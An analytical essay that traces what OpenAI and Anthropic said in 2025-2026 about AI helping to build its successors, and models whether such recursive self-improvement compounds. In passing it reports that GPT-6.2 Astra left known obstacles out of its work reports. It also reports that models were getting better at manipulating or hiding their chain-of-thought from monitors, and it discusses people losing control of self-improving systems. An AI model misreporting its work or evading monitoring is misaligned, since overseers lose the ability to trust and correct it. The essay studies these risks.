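### What GPT-5.3-Codex did

OpenAI used its boldest wording on 5 February 2026, when *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* called the new coding model the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". The announcement lists what staff had used Codex for, including some work done with early versions of the new model. The table sorts these uses by what the work could change.

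| Part of the work | What staff used Codex for | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Monitoring and debugging the run, tracking patterns over its course, analysing the quality of interactions, proposing fixes | Later versions of the model |
| Comparison with earlier models | Building applications that let researchers see how the model's behaviour differed | What researchers knew, and so perhaps later training |
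| Harness | Adapting the software around the model, finding bugs in how it presented context, tracing why the system reused so little stored work | The product's speed and reliability |
| Alpha testing (early trials before launch) | Writing simple classifiers to count clarifying questions and good or bad user reactions, building data pipelines, summarising thousands of data points | What staff knew about the model |
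| Launch | Adding and removing GPUs as traffic changed, keeping response times steady | The running service |

Only the work in the first two rows could have affected the model's weights, and only if people acted on the findings or accepted the fixes. Much of the rest took place when the model was nearly or completely finished. That work is useful, but "creating itself" is a poor description of tasks like adjusting the number of GPUs during a launch. OpenAI gave no figure for how much sooner the model was ready because of Codex, or for how many of Codex's proposed fixes the team used. Its claim of a "powerful acceleration" of its teams may well be true, but the examples can't show whether the acceleration would grow with the next model.

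OpenAI did not use the term RSI in the announcement, but the headlines came close to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself during training and deployment* kept the qualifier "helped", while The Hans India's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.3-Codex, a Self-Improving AI* described self-improvement as an ongoing property of the model, though OpenAI had listed past tasks. Other headlines said Codex "built itself". Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called that an overstatement and pointed out that some other software companies already used AI for similar jobs, such as managing deployments, debugging and handling test results.

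That correction is fair, but it leaves out one difference. If a bank uses Codex to fix its deployment scripts, the bank's software improves and Codex stays the same. At OpenAI, similar routine debugging can improve the next version of Codex, which staff can then use for more debugging.

### Two texts on one day

By August 2026, OpenAI had a team named after recursive self-improvement (RSI). A job advertisement for the team, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, described its purpose as building AI systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct" research at the company. New staff would design tests of research judgement, train models in abilities they lacked, build agents to run experiments and develop ways to measure RSI's "current and future effects". The word "current" implies that RSI was already having effects.

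On 6 September OpenAI published two texts about RSI. The blogger Willison (2026) called the day "RSI day at OpenAI" and thought RSI might be the company's new AGI (artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's long-standing goal). He noted that "Research acceleration", the report on how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, didn't spell out the abbreviation.

In that report, OpenAI said it had met the intern goal on time, "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as handling "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. This definition dropped the October 2025 requirement that the intern meaningfully accelerate researchers. OpenAI did claim such an acceleration elsewhere in the report, as a broad impression shared by many staff and consistent with its data. The definition also leaves a lot of the work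 to people, who have to turn vague research problems into tasks that an agent can do.

No outsider verified that OpenAI had met the goal, and the definition doesn't include a success rate. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's next report estimated that agents completed 35% of tasks of that length on their own in October, and a few days' work is several times longer. These figures don't refute the claim, since interns can need help, but a system could meet the definition and still be far from completing most tasks that take several days.

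Cawley's (2026) TechRadar article, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern' to carry out*, used "menial tasks" in its headline, which seems too dismissive for work that would occupy a skilled researcher for days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* gave the intern more significance, describing it as a step towards self-improving AI, which OpenAI had not promised to build.

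People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing, and make the decisions on scaling, pausing and deployment. The company also changed how it described human involvement in the system planned for 2028. In October 2025 it said the system would be "fully automated" and deliver projects "autonomously". In September 2026, with the target date unchanged, it described an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) still described a system that could set its own research questions with less human input, which is closer to the 2025 description. Both descriptions could be accurate if the system does the research and people approve it, but they imply quite different demands on those people.

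OpenAI wrote about RSI as something to make "progress toward", and distinguished "rapid", "aligned" and "full" RSI without defining any of them. It said it didn't yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely. It also wrote that its reasons for automating research "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue".

### Systems that drive their own development

In *An Alien Mind*, a more personal text also dated 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote that, based on internal results, he strongly expected that the current speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". The systems of the next few years, he wrote, would probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, and would "increasingly drive their own development". *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the essay, paraphrased him as expecting RSI in a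 few years, which is slightly stronger than what he wrote but correctly places full-blown RSI in the future.

The word "increasingly" makes RSI a matter of degree. Altman's disclaimer had implied a yes-or-no test of whether a system updates its own code autonomously. Pachocki instead described machine intelligence taking on "a larger and larger role" in its own development, including improving the computers it runs on, but he didn't say how large that role must be to count as RSI.

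Pachocki's account of how AI works also rules out much of the older meaning of RSI. He wrote that AI is "grown more than designed", produced by repeating a simple optimisation step on a vast amount of compute, and that researchers can't fully describe how the result behaves. Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to understand its own design, which Pachocki's version of RSI doesn't require. He called automated AI research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute", so the AI would presumably improve its successors by the same trial and error that people use now.

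Pachocki thinks meaningful progress on algorithms tends to accompany access to compute. If so, an automated researcher with better ideas but no more chips may speed up research less than its intelligence suggests. He expected AI to help improve the hardware too, but new chips and data centres take time to build. He did not estimate the net effect.

Pachocki was less reassuring than the company report about who is in charge. OpenAI had stated that people still make the main decisions, but Pachocki listed "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among its priorities, which suggests that he doesn't think their place is secure. He also reported that chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, was becoming less dependable. OpenAI relies heavily on this method, but models were getting better at manipulating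 their own reasoning and could do more without writing any of it down, which partly explained the decline. Someone who approves an agent's research would then know less about how the agent arrived at it.

Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was focusing its research on RSI because it believed this was "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". OpenAI had declined to put more effort into mathematics, where it thought it could improve its models, because RSI and automated alignment research seemed more urgent. He said he was not recommending a great acceleration for the whole field, and that he hoped for voluntary slowdowns.

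Kahn found the reasoning circular because Pachocki's answer to the dangers of powerful AI was to build more powerful AI. But the passage Kahn quoted makes the case for training much smarter models quickly, on the grounds that people need them to defend against dangerous AI. Pachocki's stated reason for focusing on RSI was that OpenAI would otherwise fall behind. This may be the weaker justification, because every leading company could give it, and each would give the others a reason to continue.

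The two September texts are hard to reconcile completely. OpenAI said that rapid RSI might not be an outcome to pursue, while its chief scientist, Pachocki, said that its research was aimed at RSI. The most charitable reading is that the company wanted to develop the ability and decide later how fast to use it. It would then have to decide during development, because a check before release would come too late. Pachocki did write that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

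### November 2026

In an October 2026 paper for the research organisation RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. They also noted that no leading company systematically reported how much of its models' improvement came from AI-generated ideas.

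OpenAI published some information about this on 18 November in its second report on research acceleration, which Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarised. For GPT-6 Astra, the September model, researchers who worked on pretraining credited people with every idea they considered central, and AI models helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said that Codex had contributed key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but that it started to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

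Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. The evidence is thin because it consists of a few people's memories of their own work, and it's hard to say who had an idea that emerged from a long conversation. If the accounts are right, AI had begun to contribute to the central ideas in pretraining, whereas researchers had credited those ideas entirely to people for GPT-6 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that the agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that needed close checking.

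The same report finally defined RSI, as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". Under this definition, the tools in Altman's essay would count as RSI if they sped up AI research at all, and so would the debugging that Codex did in February. The definition doesn't require compounding or an AI that designs its successor, so the term alone no longer distinguishes a coding tool from an autonomous designer. The broad definition also makes RSI easier to measure, which suits OpenAI's proposal that companies should have to report on it.

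OpenAI marked that distinction with the word "full", writing that its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". Two months earlier, Pachocki had written that the company was focusing its research on RSI, without the word "full". Claims that OpenAI is pursuing RSI and claims that it isn't may therefore refer to different things.

OpenAI's risk ratings use a related phrase, AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its "first externally released model" to reach the High threshold in that category. thezvi praised OpenAI for admitting this in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card. The rating describes how much a model could contribute to AI research, not whether a self-improvement loop is under way, and "externally released" leaves open whether an unreleased model reached the threshold earlier. Before OpenAI widened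 the model's use inside the company, it tested how the model behaved, isolated its research environments better and built a central system that can stop the tasks its models are running, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026).

OpenAI also found in tests that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A researcher who uses such a report to decide whether to build on the result could approve a flawed result even though the model had evidence of the flaw.

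## What Anthropic said about AI that builds its successor

Between October 2025 and June 2026, people at Anthropic gave several accounts of Claude's part in building the next Claude. They agreed fairly well on the facts but differed on whether to call this recursive self-improvement (RSI). In March 2026, one researcher said RSI was already happening, but three months later the company wrote that it had not yet reached that point.

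### "Bits of the next AI"

Clark (2025) described progress as a series of stages in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he gave at a conference in Berkeley that October. He said that AI had been useless for developing AI a few years earlier, and had then marginally sped up people who wrote code. By late 2025, it had reached the stage of "AI that improves bits of the next AI ...", which he said was not yet "self-improving AI". Model A, which sped up the training code for its successor, would belong to the late-2025 stage.

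He was less consistent about design. He first said he could see a path to systems "starting to design their successors", and shortly afterwards he mentioned "the system which is now beginning to design its successor". But he had described models contributing code to the tools and training systems for later models, which gives a model some influence over its successor but is far from designing it.

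Clark raised the point because he worried that a system that helps design its successor might form its own view of what the successor should be like. He said that no system did this yet, but he couldn't rule it out. Lermen worried that goals would drift because nobody knows how to pass them on reliably, whereas in Clark's version the system might change them on purpose.

Two months later, Anthropic (2025) published figures on its own staff in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August of that year. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain.

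The transcripts suggest that Claude needed less help as the year went on. Its longest run of actions (such as editing files or running commands) without a person stepping in rose from an average of 9.8 per transcript in February to 21.2 in August. But more than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. They mostly handed over tasks that were boring or easy to check, and kept strategy and design for themselves.

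The productivity figures are weak evidence. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* began by asking for the respondent's name, and people may hesitate to tell their employer that its main product doesn't help them much. Keen users were probably more likely to answer. The survey also asked about the previous year's use in bands of 20 percentage points, so the 28% is only a rough average. Anthropic itself cites work by METR, a research non-profit, which found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up on code they knew well. There is better evidence in the fact that Anthropic's engineers merged 67% more code changes per day after adopting Claude Code, although a change can be very small.

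Building new features made up 54.6% of the pretraining team's Claude Code use, and much of this was running extra experiments, which could well lead to a better successor. Other gains in the study probably wouldn't. Respondents thought they would have skipped 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, and their examples of such work included dashboards and documentation. Anthropic didn't estimate how much sooner the next model would arrive.

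Anthropic also describes a "paradox of supervision": the people who are supposed to approve Claude's work need coding skills to supervise it, but those skills may fade if Claude does the coding. In the interviews, one engineer worried more about this supervision problem than about losing the skill itself. Others did some tasks by hand to stay in practice.

### Kaplan's "ultimate risk"

On 2 December 2025, the day Anthropic published the staff study, the Guardian ran an interview with Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist. In *Ultimate Risk AI Pioneer Warns of Danger of Humans Losing Control* (Booth, 2025), Kaplan imagined an AI about as smart as its makers that makes a smarter AI, which then helps make one smarter still. The "ultimate risk" is letting AI systems continue this process by themselves. Good's 1965 argument is similar, but it starts from a machine far more intelligent than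 any human.

Kaplan expected people to face this decision by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Landymore, retelling the interview for Futurism in *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Moment That Could Doom*, wrote that Kaplan also expected AI to do "most white-collar work" within two or three years. Kaplan conceded that AI might stop improving, but he didn't believe it would. He was much less definite about what would follow if people let the process run than he was about timing. It could start a beneficial intelligence explosion or be the moment when people lose control.

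He feared that with no people in the process, humans could lose control of the AI systems and not know what the systems were doing. The loss of knowledge could easily come first. A company might still be able to switch everything off but not know that it should, because nobody there could follow the research any more.

Kaplan left the answer open because for him it depended on whether the AIs would be good for humanity, which included being harmless and allowing people to keep "agency over their lives". He also left open who would decide. Booth wrote that "humanity" would have to, and reported that Kaplan had urged governments and society to engage with the question. But humanity has no procedure for making such a decision, and a company with a capable enough model and enough chips could start the process without asking governments or society. In practice, the company would decide unless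 a government stepped in.

Clark's stages suggest that the choice may be made gradually, rather than in the single event the interview implies. If a company hands over a few more research tasks each month, it never has to make one big decision, and people might notice only afterwards that nobody was really involved any longer. The staff study shows an early part of this process, as many of the engineers Anthropic interviewed described the line between what they delegated and what they kept as a "moving target".

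Landymore was sceptical of the premise, arguing that predicting doom is a form of hype because it makes the technology sound important and distracts from its more ordinary harms. Anthropic may well benefit from this, but that doesn't show whether Kaplan was right. Landymore's stronger objection was that some prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, don't think language models can develop into the kind of system Kaplan worries about. If they're right, the decision may not come up by 2030, although it would be just as serious if another kind of AI led to it later.

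Landymore also compared Kaplan's process with distillation, an existing form of AI training AI in which a large model helps to train a smaller one. The smaller model essentially catches up with the larger one, whereas Kaplan was describing a model that surpasses the one that trained it and then trains a still better model.

Anthropic issued the warning while giving its own models more of this work. Deep Ganguli, who leads the team behind the staff study, later told TIME there was "a real tension" in talking about the risks of AI while continuing to build it. "It feels like we might be speaking out of both sides of our mouths," he said, as quoted in Transformer's March 2026 article *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*.

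### "Present" and "not yet"

The same TIME story quoted Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that RSI "in the broadest sense" was "a present phenomenon". Transformer presented the quotation as a sign that AI companies saw RSI as imminent, just after defining RSI as AI autonomously building new and improved versions of itself. But Hubinger was using the term more broadly, and nobody at Anthropic was claiming that Claude did this. His remark fits what Clark had described in October, AI that improves parts of the next AI, though Clark had called that "not yet" self-improving AI.

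As evidence, TIME reported that Claude wrote 70% to 90% of the code used in developing Anthropic's future models. The company's other figures measure slightly different things. In June, Anthropic wrote that its leadership had publicly estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Its own figure of more than 80% covered only the lines merged into production that it could trace to Claude. These figures support Hubinger's claim in the broad sense, but they don't show how much of the next model's improvement comes from Claude, since a person can write 5% of the code and still make the most important decisions.

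In the week of Transformer's article, the company launched the Anthropic Institute, a research group of engineers, economists and social scientists led by Clark. Two months later the institute published a research agenda, which reporters again read in different ways. Axios' *Intelligence explosion* said the agenda reported signs of AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and called this "a process known as recursive self-improvement". But in the same agenda the institute promised to publish ideas about the implications of "potential" RSI, so Anthropic seems to have used the term for something beyond the speed-up it was already seeing. TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it* described AI that builds a better version of itself as something that would come "some day".

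*When AI builds itself*, from June, was the first of these statements to commit to a definition of RSI, the strict one described in the first section. Anthropic called RSI in this sense "not inevitable" but thought it could come before most institutions were ready. The essay's timeline puts "autonomous agents", which run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, under "Today". The next stage, "Closing the loop", is dated "20XX?".

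Under this definition, if Claude did nearly all the work on its successor but a person still chose the research direction, Anthropic could truthfully say that RSI had not begun. But the essay isn't quite consistent about this. It refers several times to "full" recursive self-improvement, which suggests there could also be a partial kind, but the opening definition doesn't allow for one.

Clark's "maximalist" and "prosaic" versions help explain how both statements can be true. Hubinger's broadest sense is weaker than either, since it requires only that AI does some of the work of making better AI. Someone at Anthropic could therefore say that RSI in the broadest sense already exists, that prosaic RSI is probably coming, and that maximalist RSI doesn't exist yet. The company's formal definition covers only the maximalist version.

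The strict definition is useful because it describes a recognisable change in who does the work, and because people who use it won't alarm the public by announcing an intelligence explosion when engineers only have better tools. But most of the automation would take place before the definition applies, so a government that waited for a company to announce RSI in this sense would hear about it only after people had stopped doing the research.

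Journalists often loosened the definition. Scientific American described systems that build their successors "with little human input". That could apply to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person still supervises and approves the work, but Anthropic's definition requires level 5. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) referred to systems that "build, test and improve themselves", which sounds more like Yudkowsky's seed AI than one model building another. Fortune (2026) got the definition right but wrote that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause, when the company had said it would be good to have the option of one.

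### Three possible futures

Favaro and Clark set out three scenarios in the June essay. In the first, progress stalls as the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves and flatten, perhaps because good research judgement doesn't come from more data and computing power, or because the world can't supply enough chips and electricity. Anthropic considers this unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve so far without flattening. That is rather weak support, since an S-curve looks like an exponential until it starts to flatten. Even in this scenario, the company expects major changes as people learn to use existing models.

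In the second scenario, AI does most of the development work while people choose the research directions and judge the results. Efficiency gains compound, and a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this scenario, which is roughly Clark's prosaic RSI, though the essay doesn't use that name. The work that people still do would limit the pace. The essay cites Amdahl's law, the computing rule that the slowest remaining part of a process caps the overall speed, as the 180 days of other work did in the earlier training example. Anthropic staff working with Claude already come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

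The third scenario is full RSI, in which AI systems build their successors. The speed of AI development would then depend on how much computing power is available and how efficiently the systems learn to use it. People would mostly check the work of what Anthropic calls an expanding "virtual lab". Full RSI wouldn't speed up everything outside the lab. For example, learning what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades.

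Anthropic is least sure what would happen to alignment in this scenario. The models might find solutions that people haven't, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. But the occasional misbehaviour of present models might also grow with each generation until people lose control. Anthropic adds in the essay that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell which of these was happening. This is Kaplan's second fear, and it affects the other possibilities too, since nobody can rely on models to stop themselves without a way to check that they would.

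The difference between the second and third scenarios is mainly judgement about what to work on. Anthropic acknowledges the objection that this judgement matters most and that Claude may never be good at it. It replies that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude is good at. The company also thinks models may acquire this judgement after lacking it for a while, as happened with explaining jokes.

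The first part of the reply makes a good case that AI can do a lot without much originality. Anthropic also argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires research taste, because each researcher can direct far more work than before. But the acceleration compounds only if the extra work makes the next model better at speeding up research; otherwise, the gain is large but happens only once.

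### Clark's forecast for 2028

A month before the essay, in *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) had personally put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, and said he had come to this view reluctantly. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gave 30% for 2027. He didn't expect it in 2026, but thought a small model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. Frontier models would be harder, because they cost far more and involve many very capable people.

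Clark relied mostly on public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce a published result using the paper's code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. He admitted that every benchmark has flaws and asked readers to look at the overall trend.

PostTrainBench comes closest to the task he was forecasting. An AI agent receives a small model that anyone can download and has to improve its performance through further training. In April 2026 the best agents reached average scores of 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions the companies' own researchers had trained. That is impressive for an agent working alone, but it is about half the human score, and the models were far smaller than Claude. The agents were also given a benchmark to improve on, but designing a frontier model includes deciding what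 to improve.

Clark concluded that AI could already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it was unclear how much of AI research it could automate. He didn't think AI could yet invent radical new ideas, so his forecast depends either on models becoming more creative as they scale up or on the field needing less creativity than people assume. The 60% is best read as the judgement of someone who follows the research closely and works at a company with a stake in it, since he didn't calculate it from the benchmarks.

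The forecast is also easy to misread. In the newsletter, Clark defined the event as the arrival of a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", which is about what the system is able to do. Talking to Axios the same week, he described telling an AI to make a better version of itself, after which "it just goes off and does that". Later in May, according to *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford*, he showed a timeline that had AI designing successor systems in December 2028. A listener could take that as the expected date of the event, though he estimated up to a 40% chance that it wouldn't have happened by then.

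A company with a system able to build its successor would still face the decision Kaplan described, and it could refuse to let the system try. Clark's 60% doesn't include an estimate of how likely that refusal is. The Anthropic Institute's agenda proposes a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, which would test how the leaders of AI companies, their boards and governments make decisions. A drill could reveal that these groups disagree about who has the final say, but it couldn't resolve that disagreement.

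Clark also calculated how errors could build up. If a method of aligning a model is 99.9% accurate and each model uses it on the next, the accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and roughly 60% after 500. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors and that the method works as well on much smarter models as on present ones, which may be optimistic. With a new model every 240 days, as in the earlier example, 50 generations would take about 33 years, which leaves plenty of time to notice a problem, but with a new model every week they would take less than a year.

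## Does each round speed up the next?

Clark's fifty generations could take decades or months, depending on how quickly each model follows the last. People who say that RSI has begun often claim both that AI speeds up AI research and that the speed-up compounds. There is now plenty of evidence for the first claim, though little agreement on the size of the speed-up. But a company could publish impressive productivity figures for years without showing whether the speed-up compounds.

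*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this distinction by comparing the strength of the feedback from each improvement with the rate at which further research gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. If it is below 1, their effects fade. A company with very productive researchers can make rapid progress without crossing that threshold. It could also cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, so the speed of progress alone is a poor guide to whether it has crossed.

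### The growth model

Economists often assume that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones that makes this assumption, and applies it to AI.

In the model, A is the efficiency of a company's software. If A doubles, the company can reach the same capability with half the compute for training. R is research effort, and g is the proportional rate at which A grows:

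g = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, doubling it less than doubles the rate, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder as the software improves.

Now suppose that the company's compute is fixed and AI does all the research. More efficient software lets the company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises with A. If R rises in proportion to A, g is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates only if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. If r is below 1, the difficulty of research rises faster than the company's research effort, and growth slows.

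With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, r is 1.25, and each doubling of A takes about 13% less time than the one before. If β is 1.4 instead, r is about 0.71, and each doubling takes about 32% more time than the one before. The table uses a first doubling time of one year in both cases.

| Doubling of A | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1.4 (r ≈ 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 15.8 months |
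| Fifth | 6.9 months | 3 years |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 12 years |
| All ten together (about a thousandfold gain) | 5.8 years | 47 years |

With β = 0.8, the equation fits infinitely many doublings into less than eight years, which no real system could do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this kind of growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because it requires the generation time, the time to go once around the loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero. The equation treats every improvement as available immediately, while the company in the 240-day example has to wait a whole cycle. Growth could still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, and that would still be alarming.

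### Why automation matters even if r is below 1

Even if r is below 1, automating AI research would produce a large one-time gain, because it would add a lot of research effort at once.

With λ = 1 and β = 1.4 again, suppose software efficiency had been tripling each year and full automation then instantly multiplied research effort by ten. The growth rate would jump to ten times its old value and immediately start to fall, because ideas would get harder to find faster than research effort grew. It wouldn't return to the old rate until the software was about 316 times as efficient as on the day of automation. That would take about two years, compared with more than five at the old pace.

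The tenfold increase is only an illustration. In practice, a company would automate its research gradually, and each newly automated task would add research effort. Progress could therefore keep speeding up for several years even if r stayed below 1. Someone inside the company might easily mistake this for the start of an explosion.

Forecasts from before the 2026 measurements varied widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research based on interviews with AI researchers, which estimated that the pace of progress could increase by a factor of two to 20. It also reports that Davidson suggested capabilities could grow a thousandfold in a single year. A one-time gain could explain an increase of two to 20 times. A thousandfold increase in a year would take ten doublings, and if capabilities grew like A in the r = 1.25 column, the first doubling would have to take only about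 two months.

### How much faster Anthropic works

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The company also polled 130 members of its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded extras such as dashboards. Anthropic still believes the true figure was somewhat lower. In a METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

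Even if the fourfold figure were right, Anthropic wouldn't be producing models four times as fast, because researchers also compete for chips and wait for experiments to run.

Anthropic's miniature version of the training-code task gives more objective numbers. Each new Claude model has to make the code that trains a small AI model run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so comparing models is more informative than looking at any single figure.

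In contrast, AI agents have so far made only small contributions when given a harder starting point, The Decoder reports. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models a version from March 2026 that people had already optimised heavily and let them spend up to $10,000. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% of speed, so $10,000 would buy a speedup of about 4% from human experts. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that didn't work.

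In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot is a great help while there is fruit on the low branches. A company that adopts such an agent gets a one-time burst of progress, and gets another only if the next agent can find harder improvements. The move from 3-fold to 52-fold suggests that newer models can do this, but on a task that nobody had already optimised.

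In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents carried out a whole research project on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured progress as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves and shared their findings with one another.

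That is about ten times the hours two people work in a normal week, but at about $22 an hour a company could afford many such projects. The comparison is less favourable when it includes what the company gained. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and an improvement that works only on small models does little for the next Claude.

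Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions from January to March 2026 where a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%.

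Researchers had gone wrong at every one of these moments, so a model could often win by suggesting almost anything sensible. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the person's next step was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. Claude therefore seems useful as a second opinion for someone who is stuck, but a company that always let it overrule researchers would lose many good decisions. Anthropic hasn't published how often each kind of moment occurs. The rise from 51% to 64% still matters, because choosing the next step is the sort of work that would otherwise hold back a mostly automated loop.

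### How much OpenAI uses its agents

OpenAI's September figures measure how much its researchers use agents more than what they gain from them. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) per day at the prices outside customers pay. The top tenth used more than $7,000. Willison described a chart in which spending was near zero in February and around $150 to $165 in early July, then rose steeply to about $600 in late August. He guessed that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

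If he is right, part of the jump could reflect higher prices per token. But a jump is also what one would expect early in a feedback loop, when a new model arrives and researchers immediately give it more of the work on its successor. Spending figures can't separate the two explanations, because they measure cost, not results.

OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though its available compute had also grown significantly. It also reports that fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help in one of its main internal channels, and that one team had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. This evidence is modest but fairly convincing, since researchers had no obvious reason to stop asking for help unless they were getting it elsewhere.

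Most of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome, so the published success rates may be somewhat too high. OpenAI also warned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these metrics, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

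The work left to people can sharply limit the overall speedup. If agents do 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Making the agents infinitely fast would raise that only to five times.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the speed-up can sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies r by two other quantities: how much more capable a model gets when software becomes more efficient, and how much research effort the company gains when the model becomes more capable. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. (The worked example above assumed that the two other quantities multiply to exactly 1, which leaves only r.)

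They estimate r from history. If the rate of progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put both at roughly a tripling per year, which makes r about 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowdown in the simple model.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Models gain about 6.5 points each time training compute rises by a factor of 2.7, and the paper assumes that a gain in software efficiency has the same effect. If r is 1, each one-point gain would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

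To estimate the actual figure, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers essentially no speed-up at the time of the first model and a fourfold speed-up by the second, as in Anthropic's poll. On those assumptions, the speed-up grows by 9% per point, a little over half the strength needed.

The paper calls this calibration "very rough", and it could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only human work, although research also depends on compute. If AI had made researchers only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, as in METR's survey, the gain would be 2% to 4% per point.

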